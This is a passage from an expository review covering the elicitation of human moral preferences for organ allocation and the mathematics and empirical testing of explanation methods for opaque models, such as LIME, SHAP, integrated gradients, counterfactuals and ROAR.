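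Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In Study Two, models of the same person in different sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of different people. Even models of a simulated person who always followed a fixed rule agreed on only 88.6%, so part of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to at most 60 choices. Boerstler and colleagues conclude from the remaining gap of 9 points that people change how they decide from one session to the next. People may instead keep the same rule but waver at random on close calls, which the simulated person never did.

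Like disagreement between people, this instability limits a model's accuracy. If someone departs from their usual answer to a hard pair 14% of the time, a model can be at most 86% accurate on that pair. An average accuracy of 0.90 over a mixture of easy and hard pairs may therefore leave little room for improvement. The instability also matters for interpretation, because Cousins and colleagues pooled each person's sessions. If P4 changed rules halfway through, the fitted curves might describe neither rule.

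Asking better questions is not an easy solution, because the close calls that reveal the most about where a person draws the line are also the ones people answer least reliably. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) examines methods that choose the most informative next question, and warns that their assumptions may not hold for moral preferences.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested several language models on 14 choices about who should receive a kidney, which people had already made, and repeated the set 60 times. People went against the majority in 17.3% of their responses, while the models went against their own usual answer in 0.2% to 6.2%. The comparison is slightly unfair, because it compares many people with one model at a time, and a single person would also be more consistent than a group. Even so,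 a hospital that relied on one of these models instead of asking people would see little sign that people disagree. Training the models on a small number of human decisions brought them closer to people's choices, but they still did not fully reproduce people's indecision.

### Whether to copy people's shortcuts

*Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods that Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026) argues that AI systems should reason similarly to their users and report that reasoning faithfully, particularly in high-stakes decisions. It cites a survey in which many users called this similarity "essential" when they cared about the system's rationale. People could also check an explanation more easily if it used their own rules. Still, even a system that copied someone's reasoning perfectly might not be right for a hospital.

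Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), by contrast, warn in *Bounded Morality* that a machine that imitates people's moral judgements may inherit limits it does not need. People have limited time, attention and computing power, so they group cases together and follow the consequences only a few steps ahead. Kanwal and colleagues would prefer systems whose moral reasoning expands as their capacity grows. They measure the harm done by a shortcut as the loss compared with an ideal agent that considers everyone affected and every consequence.

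This objection works well for shortcuts that people use only to save effort. One interviewee in Keswani and colleagues' study seemed to narrow a hard choice down to a few features to make it manageable, and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A machine doesn't need to do this. But another interviewee treated having one dependent and having two as equivalent because the suffering would be enormous either way. That is a moral view that more computing power would not correct. Kanwal and colleagues' measure cannot settle whether the view is mistaken, because it takes the moral objective as given. The fitted curve cannot distinguish the two cases either, because a threshold looks the same whether the person adopted it out of conviction or fatigue. Researchers would have to ask people why they use a rule, or see whether they keep it when they have more time.

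*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which AI systems may use shortcuts inspired by human thinking, provided that these have a moral basis and help the system approximate what rational parties would agree to. Cousins and colleagues have already made a smaller compromise, perhaps unintentionally. Their axioms rule out some familiar human inconsistencies, such as circular preferences, and they ask whether the resulting model describes how people decide or how they would ideally decide.

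Another option is to ask people to compare system-wide results instead of patients. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue that asking people to compare patients confuses means with ends. They asked 26 people from academic communities to compare possible results for the US heart transplant system, such as more life-years per donated heart or fewer deaths on the waiting list. About 40 questions per person were enough to learn a weight for each of six goals. The average weight was 0.37 for life-years gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, and 0.04 for the distance a heart travels.

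These simple weights correctly predicted 75.8% of people's answers to further questions. For the thirteen people who had also explained their choices in writing, the weights predicted 82.3% of answers correctly. Language models given those explanations predicted at most 79.2%, a difference of only four answers out of 130. Zilberstein and colleagues then used the average weights to train an allocation policy. In a simulation based on 2019 records, it achieved 95% of the best score possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for the current US policy.

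This method avoids copying people's shortcuts for comparing patients, and the public can debate the specific weights. But the policy is a neural network, so although the weights could help to justify the policy as a whole, they would not explain why the network gave a particular heart to one patient rather than another.

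## How explanations are computed for opaque models

When a neural network selects one patient over another for a heart transplant, a separate method has to compute the explanation. Most post hoc methods change the inputs, record how the output changes, and summarise the results in a form short enough to read. They differ in which changes they try and what they report, so two methods can explain the same decision differently.

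### Imitating the model

One approach is to train a surrogate, a small readable model that imitates the opaque one. If the two models give the same output in 950 of 1,000 cases, surrogate fidelity is 95%. As with the waiting-time explanation in the kidney example, even a perfect match would not prove that they work the same way.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, describe a model with two yes-or-no inputs that always match in the data, although the model uses only one of them. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone from a city's northern postcode and refuses everyone from the southern one, and every northerner belongs to one ethnic group and every southerner to another. A surrogate that uses only ethnicity will match the model on every applicant, although the model uses only postcode. If a southerner moved north, the model would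 approve them but the surrogate would still refuse them. Until somebody moves, the surrogate would also pass Vredenburgh's test of matching the complex model on new cases.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, asks less of the surrogate, which only has to match the model near the case in question. It works as follows:

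1. Describe the case as a list of components that can be present or absent, such as the words in a text or the conditions a patient meets.
2. Switch off random selections of these components and run the opaque model on each altered case.
3. Give each result a weight that shrinks as the altered case gets further from the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few components, to the results.

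In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where f is the opaque model, z is an altered case, π(z) is its weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original case and σ, which the user chooses, sets how far away a case can be and still count.

The choice of σ can change an explanation a great deal, even when the rule and the patient stay the same. For example, a hospital rule might give priority (an output of 1) only to patients who have waited a long time and are medically suitable. For a patient who meets both conditions, switching the conditions on and off gives four cases. If LIME samples these cases equally often and halves a case's weight for each condition switched off, the best-fitting sum gives each condition a coefficient of 2/3. Each coefficient is 1/2 if all four cases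 count equally, and close to 1 if only the nearest cases count.

None of these sums fits the rule exactly. With a weight of 2/3 per condition, the surrogate predicts 8/9 for the patient, whose true output is 1, and 2/9 for someone who meets one condition, whose true output is 0. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful sum may exist if the opaque model is highly nonlinear near the case, and suggest showing users how well the surrogate fits.

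Even a rough fit can expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on test posts. For one post, LIME gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program had learned a coincidental pattern in the data, which its accuracy score did not reveal.

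### Sharing out the credit

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply it to a model's features in a method called SHAP. Start from a baseline, such as a patient who meets neither condition of the hospital's rule. Change the features to the real patient's values one at a time, record how much each change adds to the output, and average over every possible order. For feature i out of n features, this gives

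φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The term v(S) is the output when only the features in S have the patient's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

For the rule that requires both conditions, the calculation has only two orders:

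| Order | Added by long wait | Added by suitability |
|---|---|---|
| Wait first | 0 | 1 |
| Suitability first | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Now compare two other rules. One adds half a point for each condition, and the other gives a full point to anyone who meets at least one:

| Rule | Output with neither | Output with one | Output with both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
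| Half a point for each | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

A patient who meets both conditions gets the same explanation under all three rules. But if doctors later find the patient medically unsuitable, the output falls to 0 under the rule that requires both conditions, falls to 1/2 under the additive rule, and stays the same under the rule that requires only one. Someone deciding whether to contest the finding would need to know which rule applied. Switching off one condition and running the model again would show this.

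Lundberg and Lee defend Shapley values with a uniqueness theorem. Among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values have three properties:

- The contributions add up to the output.
- A missing feature gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

The theorem is correct, and all the attributions in the table satisfy it. It shows that these numbers are the only ones with the three properties, but not that they are an answer to the patient's question. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes the same general objection, that the game-theoretic problem does not match what people want to use its solutions for.

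The ranking of features can also be misleading. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) counts a feature as relevant if it appears in at least one minimal rule that explains the output. These rules are similar to the sufficient reasons that the robot planner computes. The paper proves that for some functions with yes-or-no inputs, an irrelevant feature gets a larger Shapley value than a relevant one.

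Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, since twenty features have more than a million subsets, so most software estimates the values. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP fits a weighted sum to altered cases, as LIME does, but weights the cases so that the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. The sum has to match the model exactly on the patient and the baseline, which is why the hospital's rule gives 1/2 here and not 2/3. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the estimates equal the exact values only with unlimited samples, and smaller samples can break the guarantee about changes to the model.

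### Following the slope

A neural network's software can calculate the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. This takes little computation, but it can miss a feature that affected the output. Suppose a priority score rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first six years of waiting and then stays level. For a patient who has waited 12 years, the gradient for waiting time is zero, although waiting raised the score from 0 to 1.

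Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use an example of this form to argue for integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual case x:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. In practice, the program takes between 20 and 300 steps along the line. The attributions add up to the difference between the outputs at the baseline and the case, so the 12-year wait now gets its full point. This is a fair account of how the patient differs from someone who has just joined the list, but it could lead the patient to think that another year would help.

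Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same baseline. Suppose a patient has 1 for waiting and 3 for suitability, and the overall score is the lower of the two. With a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients attributes the whole score to waiting, because waiting is the lower number all along the straight line from the baseline to the patient's values. Shapley values attribute half the score to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. For a patient who wants a higher score, integrated gradients is more useful here because only a longer wait would raise it.

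Both methods have uniqueness theorems, but the theorems are based on different properties, so they do not settle which method to choose. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) supplies corrected ones.

### Finding the smallest change

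A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the decision, without describing the model's weights. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a loan applicant who learns that the lender refused them because their income was £30,000 and would have granted the loan at £45,000. They proposed such explanations partly with European data-protection law in mind.

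To find one, a program searches for a new input x′ that produces the desired output y′ and stays as close as possible to the original x. It minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

raising λ until the output is close enough to y′. The distance d adds up the changes in all the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies among people. Suppose that incomes typically vary by £10,000 and debts by £2,000, and that the lender would grant the loan after either a £15,000 rise in income or a £4,000 cut in debt. The distances are 1.5 and 2, so the program reports the income. But many applicants would find it easier to repay £4,000 than to earn £15,000 more. Wachter and colleagues recognise this problem, and think that offering several different counterfactuals will often be more helpful than the single closest one.

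They tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score. The program suggested impossible grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4 when it used a cruder distance, but gave sensible results with the distance described above. According to one explanation, a Black student would have had an average predicted grade if the student had scored 33.5 on the exam and had been "white". This revealed that the network used race. The explanations for the three white students did not reveal it, because they mentioned only the exam score.

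Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the model once, but cannot check an attribution this way. The counterfactual covers only that one input, though. It does not guarantee a loan at an income of £50,000, and it assumes that everything else about the applicant stays the same, which is unlikely if the higher income comes from a new job. Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out these causal connections, because accurate causal models are hard to build and people can find errors in their data without them.

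### Baselines and correlated features

The hospital's rule gave each condition 1/2 because the baseline was someone who met neither. If the baseline is instead a medically suitable patient who has just joined the list, the wait gets 1 and suitability gets 0. Both results are correct, but the choice of baseline determines which contrastive question each one answers. A baseline of zero for everything is common, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. If a model gives 0.1 points per life-year gained, a gain of 12 years contributes 1.2 points against a baseline of zero and −0.3 points against an average patient who would gain 15.

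SHAP normally uses a whole population as its baseline, so it fills in missing features with other people's values. Two common methods are marginal Shapley values, which draw the missing features from everyone in the population, and conditional Shapley values, which draw them only from people who match the applicant on the features already known. The two methods give the same result if the features are unrelated, but different results if, for example, postcode is a proxy for ethnicity.

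Suppose that half of the lender's applicants live in the north. The average output is then 1/2, and a refused southerner's output is 0, so the attributions have to add up to −1/2:

| Method | Postcode | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | −1/4 | −1/4 |

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is right, because the inputs cause the output and changing the recorded ethnicity while leaving the postcode alone would not change the output. This seems correct as an account of the computation. The conditional version would still give −1/4 to each feature if the model instead read ethnicity and ignored the postcode, so it cannot show which feature the model used.

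But a lender could cite ethnicity's marginal value of zero as proof that it played no part, while refusing every member of one ethnic group. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) distinguishes proxy capacity (how far a feature can stand in for a protected characteristic) from proxy use (whether the model relies on that feature). The marginal values show that the model relies on the postcode, but an auditor would have to establish from population data that the postcode reveals ethnicity, and then ask whether the lender has a good reason to use it.

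Deleting ethnicity from the data would not have prevented any of this. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) notes that surnames and occupations can carry the same information as a postcode, and that several features together may do so even when none does alone. Banks often sort features into low, medium and high risk, but it is unclear what thresholds would work for every group. A model can also build a proxy internally. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes a model that predicts race from postcodes in an intermediate step, and argues that auditors need access to the code to identify such steps.

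*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers another method, which separates a feature's direct effect from its effect through other features. In the lender's case, if ethnicity influences where people live, its effect would be entirely indirect. The method requires knowing how the features influence each other, which people may dispute.

Researchers disagree on which version of SHAP values is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) says the marginal version is more widely used. A company that reports a "SHAP value" for ethnicity should therefore say which version it means.

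The marginal version has its own weakness. It runs the model on people who do not exist, such as a northerner from the southern ethnic group, and the outputs for these imaginary people affect the explanations given to real ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues construct a function that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero for every real case. To test whether a feature matters overall, they propose shuffling each column of the data separately, then averaging the size of the feature's SHAP values on the shuffled data. They prove that if this average is small, removing the feature has little effect on the model's output over the shuffled data.

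Correlated features also make explanations unstable when a model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of overall feature importance can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (covering every feature). The computer-checked proof relies on the Rashomon effect, in which equally good models can rank correlated features in opposite orders. Of 77 public datasets surveyed, 68% showed this instability. Averaging over at least 25 retrained models makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable features tied.

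Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP-based audits for proxy discrimination are unreliable when features are correlated. Their conclusion applies most clearly to audits of a training procedure. When a particular model has refused an applicant, a feature ranking can still be faithful to that model, even if retraining would have reversed the ranking. But a company could exploit this instability by retraining until a harmless feature ranked first.

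### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what someone can infer about a model from attributions alone. They consider questions such as whether another year of waiting would raise or lower a patient's score, with everything else unchanged. Their main theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

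- It is complete, which means that the attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline.
- It is linear, which means that if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around the patient's value, and the baseline includes values outside the range in question. Second, the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest within that range with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

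A small example with a single feature shows how the proof works. Take a patient who has waited 5 years, a baseline of 0 years, and two possible scoring rules:

| Years waited | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score under the rising rule | 4 | 8.8 | 10 | 11.2 |
| Score under the peaked rule | 4 | 12 | 10 | 8 |

Under completeness, the attribution must be 10 − 4 = 6 for both rules, because it depends only on the scores at 0 and 5 years. But one more year would raise the patient's score under one rule and lower it under the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that for any attribution and any behaviour near the patient, some model in the set has both.

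It follows that no test based on attributions can reliably tell the two behaviours apart. Let sensitivity be the lowest rate at which a test recognises a falling score, across all models where it falls, and let specificity be the lowest rate at which it recognises a rising one. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Random guessing already achieves 0.5 for both. The same limit applies to finding out whether a model depends on a feature at all, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

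The theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not show that attributions are usually wrong. Attributions might be more reliable for the models people train than for the worst ones in the set, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on this. They prove that for one family of very simple curves, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction more than a quarter of the time on average. In their experiments with trained networks, SHAP and integrated gradients also gave results close to chance. The patient sees only the number 6 and cannot tell whether attributions are reliable for this model.

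### What escapes the theorems

If the set contains only linear models, the attribution does identify the direction. The plain gradient also identifies it for any differentiable model, as long as the change is small enough. In the example above, the gradient at 5 years is positive under the rising rule and negative under the peaked one, but it would not show what happens after three more years.

The most dependable method is to run the model many times on the changes that matter. Suppose that the output cannot change faster than some limit L, and an auditor wants to know whether it changes by at least ε anywhere within a range δ. With n random trials, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the auditor will never raise a false alarm and will detect a real change with probability at least

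1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 trials give a 90% chance of detection. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and one example with ten features needs about 20,000. A regulator with access to the model can run that many trials, but a patient who has only a letter from the hospital can't.

Another option is to give up completeness or linearity. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual requirements are too restrictive. They show that for smooth models, every method that satisfies completeness and linearity and gives unused features zero resembles the gradient multiplied by the input, with a possible difference that grows with the model's curvature. They keep only linearity and build attributions from very simple functions. In one version, the attribution for a patient's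 wait is the model's average output for that wait, taken over all values of the other features. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores the internal parts of language models, has neither property because only the differences between its scores matter. The theorem therefore does not apply to it, but that is no evidence that its scores support correct inferences.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend the negative results beyond complete and linear methods. They call an explanation informative if it can rule out some pattern of outputs on other cases that the decision alone had left open. This is a low bar, since ruling out a single pattern close to the applicant's own case can be enough. Even so, several popular methods fail to clear it unless the model is known to be simple:

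| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function with a limited gradient that changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP (marginal) | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a decision tree of limited depth, or a function of limited steepness |

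SHAP fails on deep trees because an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average output and on the outputs for people who share at least one feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can produce any outputs on a sample of other people and leave the applicant's SHAP values unchanged. The same is true of additive models if each feature's curve can jump without limit, so an additive model's explanations are not necessarily informative.

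A counterfactual is more informative if it is the closest one, because no smaller change would then alter the decision. Ordinary search programs do not guarantee that they find the closest one. Günther and colleagues suggest that explanations include information about the model's stability. For example, a lender could state the most that its score can change for each £1,000 of income, and an applicant could then work out a range of incomes over which the decision would stay the same. The applicant would have to trust the lender's figure unless an auditor had checked it.

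## Experiments that test explanations of opaque models

The impossibility theorems do not show how often attributions mislead people about ordinary trained models. Experiments could answer this if researchers knew a model's true reasons. Usually they don't, so every experiment compares the explanation with a substitute, such as the effect of deleting a feature or a reason the researchers planted.

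### Removing the important features

If a feature really mattered, removing it should change the output. Two common scores build on this idea. Let s be the model's score for its decision, x the case, and R the features that the explanation calls important:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R).

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing R weakens support for the decision, and low sufficiency, because R alone supports the decision almost as well as the full input does.

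These two scores can disagree even about a very simple model. Suppose a lender gives 0.6 points to applicants who have both a steady job and a high income, and 0.3 points for savings. An applicant with all three scores 0.9. One explanation of the approval names the job, and another names the savings:

| Explanation | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
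| Steady job | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Savings | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The job scores higher on comprehensiveness, but the savings score higher on sufficiency. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that the same kind of reversal can occur between either of these scores and a third, infidelity, which measures how badly the attributions predict the change in output when the inputs shift. In their view, the demand for faithfulness leaves several choices open, such as which altered cases to compare, and people have to make those choices based on the explanation's purpose, so they do not conclude that two of the three scores must be wrong. In the example, comprehensiveness suits an applicant who wants to know which loss would hurt their application most.

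Removing a feature means putting something in its place, and the choice of replacement can decide which explanation method scores best. For example, a score might add 0.1 points per life-year gained and 0.5 per dependent. For a patient with 12 life-years and one dependent, replacing each value with zero lowers the score by 1.2 points for life-years and 0.5 for the dependent, so life-years look more important. Adding a random amount between 0 and 1 to each value instead raises the score by 0.05 and 0.25 on average, so dependents look more important. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for linear models. Integrated gradients is among the best possible methods when zeros replace the features, and the plain gradient is among the best when random noise is added to them.

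They found the same instability in a standard image network, ResNet-50. They ranked more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs by how quickly the network's score fell as they replaced the pixels each method rated most important with filler. The ranking changed greatly with the choice of filler. A reverse test, which starts from an image made only of filler and inserts the most important pixels first, gave steadier rankings, but about 80% of the methods' insertion scores came from images very unlike any in the training data. None of the usual fillers both removed the information and left a normal-looking image.

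The chief flaw of deletion tests is that a network may fail on a damaged image because it has lost the evidence it relied on, or merely because it has never seen an image like that. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much the second cause matters in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour. New networks trained on photographs damaged in this way reached 63.5%. So about 63 of the 76 points lost came from the unfamiliarity of the images, which still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

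### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every image, in both the training set and the test set.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the damaged images, five for each setting.
4. Measure their accuracy. The further it falls, the better the ranking.

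The test worked as intended on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even under the worst possible ranking, so the features it ranked highest seemed important. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until the test had removed 75% of the features and started on the informative ones.

They then tried 18 versions of attribution methods on three collections of photographs, showing general objects, birds and food. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals) did no better than choosing pixels at random, and often did worse. Two methods did far better than chance. Both compute attributions for 15 noisy copies of the image, then one takes the variance of those attributions and the other takes the average of their squares.

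These results damaged the reputation of some popular methods, but ROAR has serious problems too. It tests a retrained model, whereas the explanation was about the original. For example, the lender's model uses only postcode, in a city where postcode and ethnicity always match. If an explanation correctly names postcode, ROAR deletes it, the retrained model uses ethnicity instead, and accuracy doesn't fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when features are redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them have been removed. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues.

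ROAR also tends to give higher scores to explanations that mark solid regions than to those that mark scattered pixels. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two ways of deleting half of each bird photograph, neither using any information about the model. Networks retrained on photographs with scattered pixels missing were right 71% of the time, compared with 28% when a single solid rectangle was missing. The rectangle hides whole parts of the bird, whereas a network can roughly infer a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours.

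Blurring an explanation should therefore improve its score, since blur joins scattered dots into patches. Song and colleagues found that it did in 76 of 81 comparisons with one kind of blur and 74 of 81 with another. Yet blurring cannot add information about the model, because it is done without using the model. An earlier ROAR run on small images, reported in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), fits this account. Integrated gradients and a version of SHAP again did poorly, with no loss of accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed. The leading methods produced smooth maps, and smoothing the maps of a slightly weaker method brought its score level with theirs. A low ROAR score may therefore mean that a method's maps are speckled rather than false.

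### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed that an explanation of what a model has learned should at least change when that learning is erased. In one test, they replaced the learned weights of image networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the heat maps before and after. In another, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If the heat map for a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not be explaining the link between scans and diagnoses.

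"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether maps of the pixels that influence a network's output change when its weights are randomized. The tests used a large network for photographs and smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which produces a coarse heat map from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without any learning. People had presumably found these maps convincing because they outlined the right object.

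In the maps produced by integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had scrambled several blocks of the network. But the signs of the attributions, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the label, became unrelated to the originals almost immediately. Someone who judged the maps by eye could have missed this change.

Passing the test shows only that a method responds to the weights somehow. A method that reported random numbers generated from the weights would pass. Failing is strong evidence against a method, though later work found it less conclusive than it first seemed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) broadly confirmed the pattern, finding that every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to scrambling. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021)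 showed that the results depend on the images. If a picture contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to that object, so similar maps do not prove that the method ignores the model.

### Planting a known reason

The same paper suggested a better comparison. The researchers put two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a shape, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Because they chose the task, they knew which object each network ought to use. The maps highlighted the right object in each case and differed from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed, so these checks gave no reason to prefer either.

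Planting a known reason for a model's decisions comes closest to providing a true answer against which to check explanations, and it can expose faults that other tests miss. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of small tests broadly of this kind, notes that the usual metrics give only a rough idea of how a method compares with others. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses text in which no word or position carries any information about the label, so a method that keeps favouring certain words or positions must be biased towards them. It also warns that comprehensiveness and sufficiency may be hard to interpret on such text, because if the model has found no signal, there is nothing important to delete.

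A related question for language models is whether a model used a supplied document or relied on what it had already learned. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* tested this with artificial documents and found that highlighted words were not necessarily a good guide to the model's use of a document, even when they scored highly on faithfulness. A good deletion score in one setting therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation will answer a user's question correctly.

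Planted tests are limited because researchers control the data but not what the network learns from it. A network trained to name shapes might use some accidental feature that always accompanies them, and a correct explanation would then fail the test. Planted reasons are also usually simple. A method that can tell whether a network used a digit or a shape may still fail on a credit model that combines twenty correlated facts.

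### Comparing explanations of the same case

When two methods explain the same decision in incompatible ways, at least one is a poor guide to it, and researchers can discover this without knowing the true reason for the decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, began by interviewing 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

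Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on several kinds of data. Two of the datasets concern ethical decisions. One has seven features for each of 4,937 defendants, whom COMPAS had labelled high or low risk, and the other has twenty features for each of 1,000 German loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the defendants, they compared how each pair of methods ranked the seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger for the loan data, perhaps because there were more features to rank. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

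Other data gave more varied results. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs divided into large regions, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the regions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was only 0.001 between integrated gradients and a method that averages noisy gradients when they ranked single pixels.

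In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of explanations for the same defendant and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time when it was one of the two. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible explanation, which could easily be the less faithful one. Of the 14 who encountered such disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

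Two methods that disagree can both be right if they use different baselines, because each explains the output by contrast with a different baseline. Agreement is only weak evidence that an explanation is correct, since similar methods share mistakes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would reduce confusion for analysts but would not show that the shared explanation was correct.

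### Which rankings hold across metrics

Since 2025, larger benchmarks have tested the metrics along with the methods. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on models that read scanned documents, using 17 metrics, eight datasets and four models. Only a few methods did consistently well. The best overall was occlusion, which covers part of the input and records how much the output changes. Several faithfulness metrics agreed moderately or strongly with each other, but monotonicity and a version of infidelity that uses random noise gave unreliable results.

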